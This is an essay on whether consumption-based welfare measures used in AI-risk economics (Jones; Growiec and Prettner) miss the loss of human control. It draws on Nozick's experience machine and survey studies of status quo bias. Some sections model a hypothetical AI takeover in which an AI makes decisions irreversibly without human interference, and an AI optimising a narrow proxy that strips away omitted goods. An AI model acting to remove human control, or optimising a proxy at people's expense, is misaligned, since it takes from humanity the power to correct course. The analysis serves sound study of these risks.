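# Scoring a comfortable life without control: the experience machine, objective-list theories and consumption-based welfare measures

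## What a consumption-based score counts and what it holds fixed

Economists who weigh the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against its risks need a way to compare possible futures. They usually use a consumption-based score, a number that depends on how much people consume and how long they survive. Some futures are easy to rank with such a score. One in which incomes double scores higher than one in which they stagnate, and both score higher than extinction.

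A harder case is a future in which AI makes every consequential decision. People are rich and healthy, and nobody deceives them about who is in charge. They can still pick a meal or a film, but they cannot reverse what the AI decides. They have lost both individual control, a person's power to direct his or her own life through choices that make a difference, and collective control, humanity's power to decide and revise the course of its own future. The standard score for this future is close to the maximum, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

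### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it, and "welfare" has the same meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this from moral goodness: a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the giver is still an open question.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. According to mental-state theories, only how a life feels from the inside makes it better or worse for the person living it. Hedonism is the mental-state theory on which only pleasure and pain count. According to preference-satisfaction theory, also called desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On objective-list theories, certain goods, such as friendship or achievement, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionism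 is the view that a good life develops and exercises the capacities central to human nature, and some philosophers use it to explain why particular goods belong on the list.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people. Economists could infer preferences from choices and value them in money. The consumption-based score is based on this method. It values a year of life by what people give up to keep it.

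### Building the score

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when it would be worth continuing with an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. (Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford; the journal version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights*.) The building block is flow utility, written u(c), the value of one year of life to a person who consumes c during that year. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Any other number would do as well, but with death at zero, a year that people would rather live than miss has to score above zero. The function is

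u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person divided by today's average in the United States, roughly $40,000. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are, so utility has no ceiling. With γ = 2, the function simplifies to ū − 1/c, and each doubling closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of ū.

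Jones also adds the constant ū (read "u-bar") because the consumption term is negative when γ is above 1, so without a positive constant every life, however rich, would score below death. Jones bases its size on the value that economists put on reducing the risk of death, which is around $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford business school alumni, that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000. Spread over 40 years, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption.

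A year of life today is therefore worth about six years of consumption. Marginal utility is 1 at c = 1, so flow utility today must equal 6. With γ = 2, this means ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7, while with log utility ū = 6. The table shows what this implies for richer people, and its last column gives the total extinction risk that Jones found worth accepting in a simple gamble.

| γ | ū | Flow utility today | At 55 times today's consumption | With unlimited consumption | Extinction risk worth accepting |
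|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 | 6 | 10 | no ceiling | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.98 | 7 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.5 | 2% |

In the gamble, running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. (Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up".) Since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the 1 per cent risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so a planner who maximises the score would keep running the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and the planner would stop once it is worth ten years of consumption.

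With log utility the ratio takes 40 years to get there, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 in 3. With γ = 2 the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. These results are sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, against a gain of 10 per cent, so the planner never starts, even with log utility.

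In the logarithmic version (γ = 1), or with any lower γ, a planner who could have infinite consumption at once would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones calls this result "unappealing". Many economics papers use values of γ above 1, and γ = 2 is the more sensible setting for the test case.

Length of life enters the score separately from consumption. At γ = 2 it can matter more than wealth, because extra years are not subject to the upper limit on utility from consumption. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With growth at 10 per cent, this increases the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent.

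If people in the test case consume 55 times as much as Americans do today, each year of their lives scores 6.98, compared with 6 today. If they also live twice as long, the undiscounted total for a life more than doubles. A second future with the same consumption and lifespans, but in which people govern themselves, gets the same yearly score and the same total, because consumption is the only input to u and survival only changes how many years are added up.

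### The score after an AI takeover

The omission does little harm in Jones's own model, because everyone either dies or lives as before but richer. The 2023 paper does open with the worry that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but its equations include only annihilation. In the 2026 talk, Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves, then treats the danger as a risk of death.

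Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include a future in which people survive the loss of control. They start from "transformative AI", meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans. If it arrives, it may or may not take over. In a takeover, as they define it, the AI makes the most important decisions by itself and humans cannot interfere. They expect this to be irreversible. The outcome then depends on whether the AI's goals fit long-run human flourishing and whether the AI is corrigible, which for them means that it keeps correcting its picture of human welfare as new information comes in. If both hold, the result is the scenario they call "cornucopia". This scenario matches the test case, except that Growiec and Prettner do not specify whether people are undeceived.

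The takeover also explains why the cornucopia is so rich. In the model, human decision-making is a bottleneck. Growth stays near its historical 1.75 per cent a year as long as people make the important decisions, but it could reach something like 20 to 30 per cent if AI makes them. Since the wealth and the loss of control both result from AI making the important decisions, one can't simply assume a version of this future that has the wealth without the loss of control.

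Growiec and Prettner measure welfare in cornucopia as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt,

where the integral runs from the moment of takeover into the indefinite future, C(t) is consumption at time t, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts later years. A benevolent human planner facing no extinction risk would maximise exactly the same expression. Growth is faster after the takeover, so consumption is higher at every later date, and u rises with consumption. The integral therefore comes out larger than it would without a takeover, whatever the degree of risk aversion, provided both totals are finite. Growiec and Prettner conclude that cornucopia is "always strictly preferred", because it speeds up growth "without incurring any additional costs or risks". No evidence about life under AI rule went into that conclusion. It follows from the choice to let u depend on consumption alone.

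Growiec and Prettner do take disempowerment seriously, defining doom as either human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They list "loss of agency and purpose in an automated world" and the loss of social ties among the threats that could accumulate after a takeover. They also call GDP per capita an imperfect proxy for human flourishing and concede that nobody knows the true form of u.

Growiec and Prettner represent these mounting threats by a hazard rate, the chance at each moment that humanity comes to an end, after which utility is zero. A loss of agency therefore lowers the score only by making that end more likely. If people lose their agency and then live on in comfort for ten thousand years, the score does not fall. A comfortable but powerless population is classed either as cornucopia, with a full score, or as doom, with none, so the measure cannot represent the view that such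 lives are good but damaged.

In the equation, the AI maximises only consumption. The verbal definition of cornucopia leaves room for an AI whose goals fit human flourishing perfectly to protect human control too, if control is part of flourishing. But an AI that gave humans back the power to interfere would undo the takeover, and with it the growth that made the scenario attractive.

### Consumption as a proxy

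Economists defend consumption as a proxy whose use commits nobody to a theory of well-being, a defence as old as welfare economics. *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* explains that Arthur Cecil Pigou, whose *Wealth and Welfare* appeared in 1912, took welfare to mean the same thing as good and economic welfare to be only one component of it. In a passage that the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, Pigou grants that economic welfare is no "barometer of total welfare" and finds this "of but slight importance". He argues that people want to learn how some cause that statesmen or private persons could introduce would change welfare, not how large welfare is altogether.

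For most policies this is a good argument. If a new railway raises consumption and leaves friendship, family life and political freedom unchanged, it raises well-being, and we can conclude this without knowing what share of well-being consumption makes up. The argument is stronger if the other goods tend to improve as incomes rise.

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, measured welfare in 134 countries using consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. They asked what fraction of American consumption would leave a person indifferent between living a year as a random American and living a year as a random inhabitant of another country. France's consumption per person was 66 per cent of the American level in 2000, but longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each added roughly ten percentage points, which brought France to 94 per cent. Across all the countries, the measure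 had a correlation of 0.95 with GDP per person.

That number supports the defence less than it seems to. Consumption is a large part of the broader measure, so some of the correlation is automatic. More importantly, the measure leaves out the goods at issue in the test case, and a high correlation between GDP and longevity is no evidence about GDP and self-government. Jones and Klenow state that they make no allowance for the direct benefits of the natural environment, public safety or political freedoms. In the *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, Jones and Klenow (2016) add altruism within families and the quality of health to the list of things the measure misses or captures badly.

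Jones and Klenow's treatment of leisure shows how an economist could repair an omission of this kind. Flow utility in their model is ū + log C + v(ℓ), where ℓ is time away from work and v(ℓ) is the value of that time. Because people give up wages for leisure, Jones and Klenow can use the after-tax wage of an average American worker to set its value. An economist could add a similar term for control, but its size would be hard to estimate because nobody buys or sells a share in humanity's power to change course.

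Growiec and Prettner, writing in another context, describe how the assumption behind the proxy can break down when an AI has "too narrow" a proxy for human consumption. Such an AI maximises the goods in its objective and cuts any omitted good to the minimum, since providing it uses resources and adds nothing to the objective. Their examples include fresh water and oxygen, which people die without. Control fits the same pattern, even though nobody dies from losing it. In their model human decision-making slows growth, so an AI that maximises discounted consumption would remove it. Unlike the railway, which happened to leave other goods alone, the process that raises consumption here also reduces control.

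### What the constant contains

If freedom, friendship and the rest are worth something, they should be included somewhere in Jones's function. Jones describes ū as the maximum flow utility a person can reach and does not break it down further, but the natural reading is that ū includes these goods.

The 7 comes from the value of reducing the risk of death, which is the value of having more of the lives that people actually lead. Those lives contain friends and children, and also the power to quit a job, leave a marriage or vote out a government, so the value of a year includes all of these. The model then takes off one unit because consumption is limited, and puts everything else into a single constant. Suppose that k units of the 7 come from control and the rest from other goods. The data on risk fix only the total, so k = 0 fits them as well as k = 3 does. As long as control does not change,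 an economist can safely ignore the difference, for the same reason that Pigou could ignore the gap between economic and total welfare.

The constant seems to fit poorly outside the population it was estimated from. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, flow utility reaches zero at one-seventh of today's American average, about $5,700 a year, and anyone who consumes less than that counts as worse off than dead. Very many people live on less and plainly don't think they would be better off dead. Jones and Klenow had a similar problem with their own function. Some parameter values gave negative flow utility to people in the poorest countries, which they note may understate welfare there. Perhaps the curve is too steep at the bottom, or perhaps a constant fitted to Americans misses some of what makes a poor life worth living. In the test case the error would be in the opposite direction, because the constant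 would include the value of goods that people no longer have.

Growiec and Prettner's function has no separate ū, but its constant term raises the same issue. They set flow utility to zero at bare subsistence. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, this fixes the constant at 1 and makes flow utility 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. A person at subsistence with every freedom and many friends therefore scores the same as someone who is dead.

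The objection to giving the test case 6.98 is that AI may take away part of what the constant stands for. A year of life there would then be worth 7 − 1/c − d, where d, the control loss, is the value of the goods that disappear along with control. Unlimited consumption can add at most one unit to today's 6, so d would not have to be large to matter. But the constant also covers pleasure, company and health, and people in the test case can keep all of those. If a life is only as good as it feels, and these lives feel wonderful, then d is zero.

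## Testing whether feeling is all that matters: the experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) devised a thought experiment to test whether a life is only as good as it feels. *The Experience Machine* describes a device that can give people any experience they want. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and neuropsychologists stimulate it so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, and what could matter to you apart from how your life feels "from the inside".

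The passage is on pages 42 to 45 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a work of political philosophy, straight after a discussion of what people may do to animals. Nozick's immediate point is that we need to know what else matters to people, and whether that applies to animals as well, before we can reasonably claim that only an animal's felt experiences limit how we may treat it. He doesn't mention well-being. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reports that Fred Feldman therefore reads the passage as a psychological claim about what people value, not an argument about what is good for them. Nozick's later book *The Examined Life* (1989) is harder to read that way, because it calls plugging in "a question of value" and asks whether it would be the very best life, or tie for best.

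### The two versions and their ground rules

In the 1974 version, customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. After each two years, they spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing the next two. While they are inside, they believe that everything is really happening. In 1989 Nozick dropped the breaks. People can program the machine for a day, a week, a year or the rest of their lives, but he asks only about the last option, and nobody inside remembers entering.

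Nozick's first version of the experience machine, from 1974, already offers to plug people in "for life", in two-year blocks with breaks between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* entry overstates how much the second version differs by describing the first as plugging in for two years and the second as plugging in for life. Some people turn down the 1974 offer because they think coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist can agree with them, because their objection is about how the life would feel, so it gives no evidence that anything besides feeling matters.

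Both versions set conditions, and anyone who ignores them is answering a different question. Readers have to assume that the machine works and set aside their duties to other people, since everyone else can plug in too. In 1974 Nozick tells readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines, while in 1989 friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide them. A few moments of distress before plugging in shouldn't count for much against a lifetime of bliss. The 1989 machine also has an optional random device for anyone who would miss uncertainty.

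Nozick also sets aside whether anyone could build the machine, how you know that you aren't already in one, whether its experiences make up a real world of their own, and the fact that it would be better than a life of torture. He warns readers against answering by applying a theory they already hold. People convinced that only experience matters will accept the machine, but their answer repeats that conviction and so cannot test it. He asks these readers to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse.

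### Three reasons to refuse

Nozick expects most people to refuse, and he gives three reasons. One is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He thinks that in some cases they want the experience only because they first want to do the thing.

Nozick also thinks that people want to be a certain sort of person. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide" and describes someone who has spent years in the tank as an "indeterminate blob". In his view, there is no answer to whether this person is courageous, kind or witty, because the person is no longer any particular way.

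His third reason is that the machine confines users to a reality no deeper than what people can construct, while many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so heatedly about psychoactive drugs. Some see the drugs as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality, so both sides care about what the user is in contact with.

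To test the second reason, Nozick imagines a transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, as long as they remain themselves. You could use it to become courageous and kind, and then plug into the experience machine. If only experiences and character mattered, the two machines together would supply everything. Nozick thinks people would still refuse, so something else must matter as well. He adds that a lack of connection between the experiences and the new character can't be the whole explanation, because the experience machine could offer only experiences that are possible for a person of that sort.

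The test supports Nozick's conclusion only if people keep their character in the tank. If they don't, as the second reason implies, they would lose their new courage and kindness when they plug in, and anyone who refuses could still be refusing for the second reason. Perhaps character survives in the tank in the way that a brave person is still brave when asleep. That is reasonable to suppose, but it makes the "indeterminate blob" look like an exaggeration.

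Nozick adds a result machine for people who want to make a difference in the world, and suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality. In the 1989 book, he explains that this contact includes exploring reality, changing it, sharing it with other people and choosing freely. He thinks a machine that gave everyone in the tank coordinated parts of the same illusion would be less objectionable, but still objectionable.

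### From a refusal to a claim about well-being

Even if nearly everyone refuses, it takes an argument to get from there to a conclusion about what is good for people. Some philosophers have read Nozick as offering a deduction:

1. Most reasonable people would refuse to plug in, although life on the machine would feel better.
2. So most reasonable people value contact with reality for its own sake.
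3. So contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. If a mental-state theory is true, nothing is good for people in itself except how their lives feel.
5. So every mental-state theory is false.

The deduction has two gaps. Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because people might refuse out of fear of the device. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because what people value isn't necessarily good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wealth, which most people value, though someone who doesn't value it isn't necessarily making a mistake. One could close the second gap by adding the premise that whatever most reasonable people value for its own sake is good for them, but defenders of mental-state theories have no reason to accept that premise.

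Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, considers a different deduction, which starts from the premise that if a mental-state theory were true, most people would want to plug in. She points out that this premise may be false, because people want things other than their own good. She would refuse the machine herself because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. Nozick's rule about duties to others doesn't cover this wish. An experimenter could ask people to consult only their self-interested desires, but separating those from their other desires requires a theory of well-being, and the dispute is about which theory is true.

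The better argument is an inference to the best explanation. Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten published a version in 2013, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out premise by premise. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Life on the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people still prefer reality.
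3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to them in this way is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain, as people feel them from the inside, are good or bad for people in themselves.
6. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

This version can handle the example of wealth. The best explanation of why people want money is that it buys other things, so wanting it doesn't show that it is good in itself. People might likewise want to be in touch with reality because this helps them get what they enjoy. But the machine already provides all the enjoyment, so people who understand the ground rules have no such reason to stay outside.

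The inference can be challenged at premises 3 and 4, because each is supported only to the extent that it explains people's responses better than the alternatives do. Fear of the device or attachment to one's present life might explain the refusals better than premise 3 does, and people's survey answers change considerably with the wording. Even if reality does matter to people, evolution or habit might explain this better than premise 4 does, as some hedonists argue.

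If the argument succeeds, it refutes every mental-state theory, since premise 5 holds for all of them once "how life feels" replaces "pleasure and pain". This sets it apart from older objections to hedonism. Hawkins gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that dulled his thoughts. If Freud chose well, pleasure isn't the only valuable experience, but a mental-state theory can accommodate this by counting clear thinking as another experience that is good for people. The same reply doesn't work against the experience machine, which can provide the experience of thinking clearly along with any other.

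A theory about preferences can be a mental-state theory too. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection. On this view, if you strongly want not to be deceived, it is good for you to believe that nobody is deceiving you, whether or not the belief is true. The experience machine is therefore as much of a problem for Preference-Hedonism as for hedonism. The argument does not refute the usual preference-satisfaction theory, which is not a mental-state theory because well-being on that theory depends on whether people actually get what they want.

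The argument also doesn't settle how good life on the machine would be. Hawkins notes that many students think the machine would be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum with little hope of anything better. They may well be right, but hedonism has the stronger implication that life on the machine is the best life anyone could choose. A critic of hedonism only has to deny that, and can still rank life on the machine above a great many real lives.

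### Two lives that feel the same

Many of the problems with the thought experiment come from asking readers what they would choose. Bramble thinks Nozick's argument never depended on that choice, which only makes an intuition vivid. He suggests asking directly whether plugging in would be best for someone whose machine never in fact breaks down.

The philosopher Roger Crisp went further in 2006 and removed the plugging in altogether. He compares two complete lives. The first is pleasant, rich and autonomously chosen, and includes writing a great novel, making important scientific discoveries, and showing courage, wit and love. The second feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but the person spends all of it on an experience machine. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, turns the comparison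 into a short argument:

1. The real life is higher in well-being than the simulated one.
2. If hedonism is true, it is not higher.
3. So hedonism is false.

The same argument works against any mental-state theory. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) describes the argument's target as the thesis that two people can differ in well-being only if their experiences feel different.

Hawkins tells Crisp's story with twins. Molly lives a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Neuropsychologists take Polly away just after birth and connect her to a machine that gives her the same experiences as Molly, moment for moment, for 100 years. She dies content and never learns the truth.

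This story gives readers little reason to fear the machine, because Polly's life is already over and her machine never failed. People deciding whether to plug in face an uncertain future, and they find it hard to stop worrying that the machine will fail.

People tend to overvalue what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias, and this could lead them to refuse the machine simply because they live outside it. In the comparison, nobody moves from one life to the other, and neither life is the reader's own. The reader is therefore not making a decision about entering the machine that could be swayed by this bias, or by wishes that have nothing to do with well-being, such as Hawkins's wish to know how her loved ones are doing.

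In the 1990s, the philosopher Shelly Kagan published an everyday version of the comparison that needs no science fiction. As Weijers and Nicholls retell it, two businessmen die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One of them was right. The other man's wife was cheating on him, his children and the community were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business was about to go bankrupt. The two lives felt the same, so if the first man's life was better for him, something other than feeling matters. In the 1989 book, Nozick similarly observes that few parents would want a child to live happily among people who secretly despise him.

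These examples introduce new distractions. Other people have treated the second businessman badly, and Polly's neuropsychologists stole a baby, so readers may be reacting partly to the wrongdoing. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that the real life in Crisp's comparison contributes to the world and the simulated one does not, so people may prefer the real life on moral grounds. Lin's version partly avoids this problem, because nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine. A stricter test could compare two lives that have equally little effect on anyone else.

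Bramble worries instead that the new comparison, though cleaner, weakens the objection to hedonism. He finds it much easier to believe that Molly and Polly are equally well off than that plugging in halfway through life would be best for someone. Lin himself claims only that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism, without decisively ruling it out.

Weijers and Nicholls think the comparison is unfair in a more basic way. The real life offers everything the simulated one does, plus contact with reality as a "freebie". Nobody should be completely certain that this contact is worthless, so a sensible person would choose the real life as a precaution. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, explains this as a matter of rational choice. If contact with reality is good for us, only the real life gives us the most well-being, and if it isn't, both lives give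 us the same amount. Even a convinced hedonist with a trace of doubt should therefore choose the real life.

The same argument can be made against other theories. Suppose two lives satisfy a person's desires equally well, but only one is pleasant. Someone who believes that only satisfied desires count should still pick the pleasant life, in case pleasure matters too. It would be silly to treat that choice as a refutation of their theory.

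This is a good reason to distrust surveys that force people to choose one of the two lives. It is a weaker objection to Lin's first premise, which is a judgement about how good the lives are. Weijers and Nicholls regard choosing a life and intuitively valuing it more highly as equivalent in most cases, but the two can differ. A person might think that two sealed boxes are equally likely to be empty and still pick the one that comes with a free pen. If "equally good" was an available answer, someone who judges that Molly had a better life than Polly is doing more than picking the safer option.

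### What a scorer can take from the test

The freebie problem does show a drawback of the improved comparison. Weijers and Nicholls give both lives 7 out of 10 for experience, and give the real one 9 and the simulated one 1 for reality. Let w be the weight of a point of reality relative to a point of experience. The real life is then worth 7 + 9w and the simulated one 7 + w, a difference of 8w, which is positive whether w is 2 or 0.001. So from the judgement that Molly had the better life, we can infer that w is above zero but not how large it is.

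We could learn more from Nozick's original question, because the machine there offers a better experience than reality does. Suppose that the simulated life scored 10 for experience and the other figures stayed the same. The real life would be better only if 7 + 9w were greater than 10 + w, so anyone who judged it better would be giving reality a weight above 3/8. But people usually answer this question by imagining that they are about to plug in, so their fears and attachments affect their answers. Weijers and Nicholls propose a compromise, in which people rate two strangers' completed lives, a very happy one on the machine and a slightly happy one in reality.

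It is also unclear what Polly lacks, and Hawkins separates two explanations. The facts of Polly's life may not be as she wants them to be. For example, she wishes to visit Japan and never goes, although it seems to her that she does. Or the problem may be that she doesn't know the truth about her life. These explanations lead to different verdicts when a wish comes true without the person knowing it, or when it fails and she knows. The table compares four lives that are otherwise identical, first on a theory that counts only whether wishes come true and then on one that counts only knowledge.

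| What happens to Polly's wish | Only the facts count | Only knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| It fails, and she knows | worse | better |
| It comes true, and she knows | better | better |
| It fails, and she never knows | worse | worse |
| It comes true, and she never knows | better | worse |

People in the test case who want to govern themselves are in the first row. They don't get what they want, and they know it because nobody deceives them. They lose something if actually getting what they want matters, but not if only knowing the truth about it does. In the machine, Polly neither gets what she wants nor knows that she doesn't, so our reaction to her life can't settle which explanation is right.

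Crisp has since come to doubt that reality itself is what people miss. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he imagines a machine that connects many people to a single virtual world, where they make choices, form friendships and achieve things together. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro takes the same planning and skill as climbing the real one, and carries the same risks. He finds it hard to see what such people lack, and thinks philosophers would do better to ask directly which goods other than pleasure increase well-being. Nozick viewed a shared machine less favourably, and people who share his reaction will put some weight on reality itself.

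The experience machine therefore removes one argument for setting the control loss d at zero, namely that only feeling counts. It doesn't show that d is above zero, because people in the test case live in the real world with real friends. It also doesn't settle the size of d, since someone who thinks Molly had a better life than Polly could accept a loss of either 0.1 or 3.

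## Checking the intuition against survey evidence

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and when philosophers began running surveys, most people did. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Professional philosophers give similar answers. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, and 13 per cent said they would enter or leaned towards entering.

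The argument from these refusals also works only if people refuse because reality matters to them. Experimenters have tested this by changing details that have little to do with reality, and people's answers changed a lot.

### Asking people who are already inside

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a reversed version of the thought experiment. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave the machine. De Brigard put this question to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, and varied what he told them about their real lives. The Chronicle reports the results for three versions, and Weijers reports the result for the one in which real life is unfamiliar.

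| What students learn about their real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| It is nothing like the life they know | 41% | 59% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Writers often quote the 13 per cent figure without mentioning that the real life in the scenario was in prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, reports that only 13 per cent chose reality when they imagined being connected already, and treats this as evidence that people prefer whatever life they have. The prison version is poor evidence for that, because someone who values reality highly can still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell.

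The Monaco version is more informative. The artist's life is real and sounds more enjoyable, so a hedonist and someone who values reality should both want to leave, yet half the students chose to stay. Perhaps some of them doubted that money would make them happier for long. The samples were tiny, with 24 students in each of the three versions that the Chronicle reports. The prison figure represents only three people, and the Monaco result of 12 out of 24 is compatible with a true share of about 30 to 70 per cent.

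### How much status quo bias could explain

De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, links it to the finding that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey, and only about 10 per cent swapped when given the chance. In another study, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent preferred the combination they already had. A second group of customers had a different combination and mostly preferred it, but only 6 per cent of the first group wanted that one.

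Comparing people who start in reality with people who start in the machine gives a rough estimate of the strength of status quo bias. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, the unbiased share choosing reality would lie halfway between the 84 per cent in Weijers's survey and the 54 or 41 per cent in De Brigard's, at 69 or 63 per cent. Status quo bias would then add 15 to 22 percentage points to the share refusing the machine. This estimate is shaky because De Brigard never tested Nozick's version on his students. Nozick's machine also offers much better experiences than reality, while most of De Brigard's students could only guess which life would be more pleasant.

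Some attachment to the life one has is rational. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they know. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested how much this matters on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. He asked 140 of them to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, free of illness and disability, with simulated versions of their favourite people. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should accept.

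Another 101 people read the same description, with the added detail that their family, friends and dependants had all moved into machines of their own and were permanently out of reach. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent.

The increase of 26 points suggests that many people refuse the machine because they don't want to leave particular people behind, which is neither a bias nor a general attachment to reality. But the addition also makes reality much lonelier and presumably less pleasant, so some of the increase could come from people who care about pleasure. The 32 per cent who still refused are a problem for hedonism if they took the description at face value, because they preferred a real life without their family or friends to a much happier simulated one.

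### Choosing for a stranger

Reversing the thought experiment makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours staying there. In his 2014 paper, Weijers tried to write a scenario in which the bias favours neither side. A stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. Boris must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing.

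Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends and society, and asked what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself. This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine. (Accounts of the sample size differ, but a footnote by Weijers puts it at 77, which fits a result of 42 to 35.)

Weijers also tested intermediate versions, and in his 2018 talk he used them to break down the gap of roughly 40 points between Nozick's scenario and this one. Acceptance rose by 16 points when he removed distracting features from Nozick's wording but still asked people about themselves. It rose by 12 more when they chose for a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine.

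Only the last of these changes deals with the status quo alone, so 12 points is a low estimate of the bias. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens people's attachment to their own lives, so 24 points is a reasonable high estimate. From both sets of results, I estimate that status quo bias explains between a seventh and a little over a quarter of the refusals in Nozick's scenario.

Even with these influences reduced, 45 per cent chose reality for Boris, although he would enjoy his life much less there. If everyone judged as hedonism implies, nobody would have chosen it. Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

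In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) points out that people who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think that reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more students preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco.

To test the idea, Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk. Seventy-three of them (90 per cent) said the real life would be best for him. Seven of the eight who chose the machine seemed, from their explanations, to have ticked the wrong box or to have believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

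The survey did not offer "equally good" as an option, though that is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. Cosker-Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote about reality mattering in itself. Cosker-Rowland also argues that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two options.

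The last part of this reply doesn't resolve the freebie problem, which gives even a nearly convinced hedonist a reason to tick "real life". The written explanations are better evidence, because people who ticked it only as a precaution would have little reason to write that reality matters in itself. The result probably reflects a widespread judgement, although the 90 per cent figure may be too high.

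### People who reject the terms of the story

Imaginative resistance means refusing to accept something that a thought experiment stipulates. For example, someone might turn down the machine because it could break down, even though it works in the story. Weijers asked his students to explain their choices and found this resistance in 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine. Another 10 per cent showed what he calls overactive imagination, adding features that the story doesn't contain.

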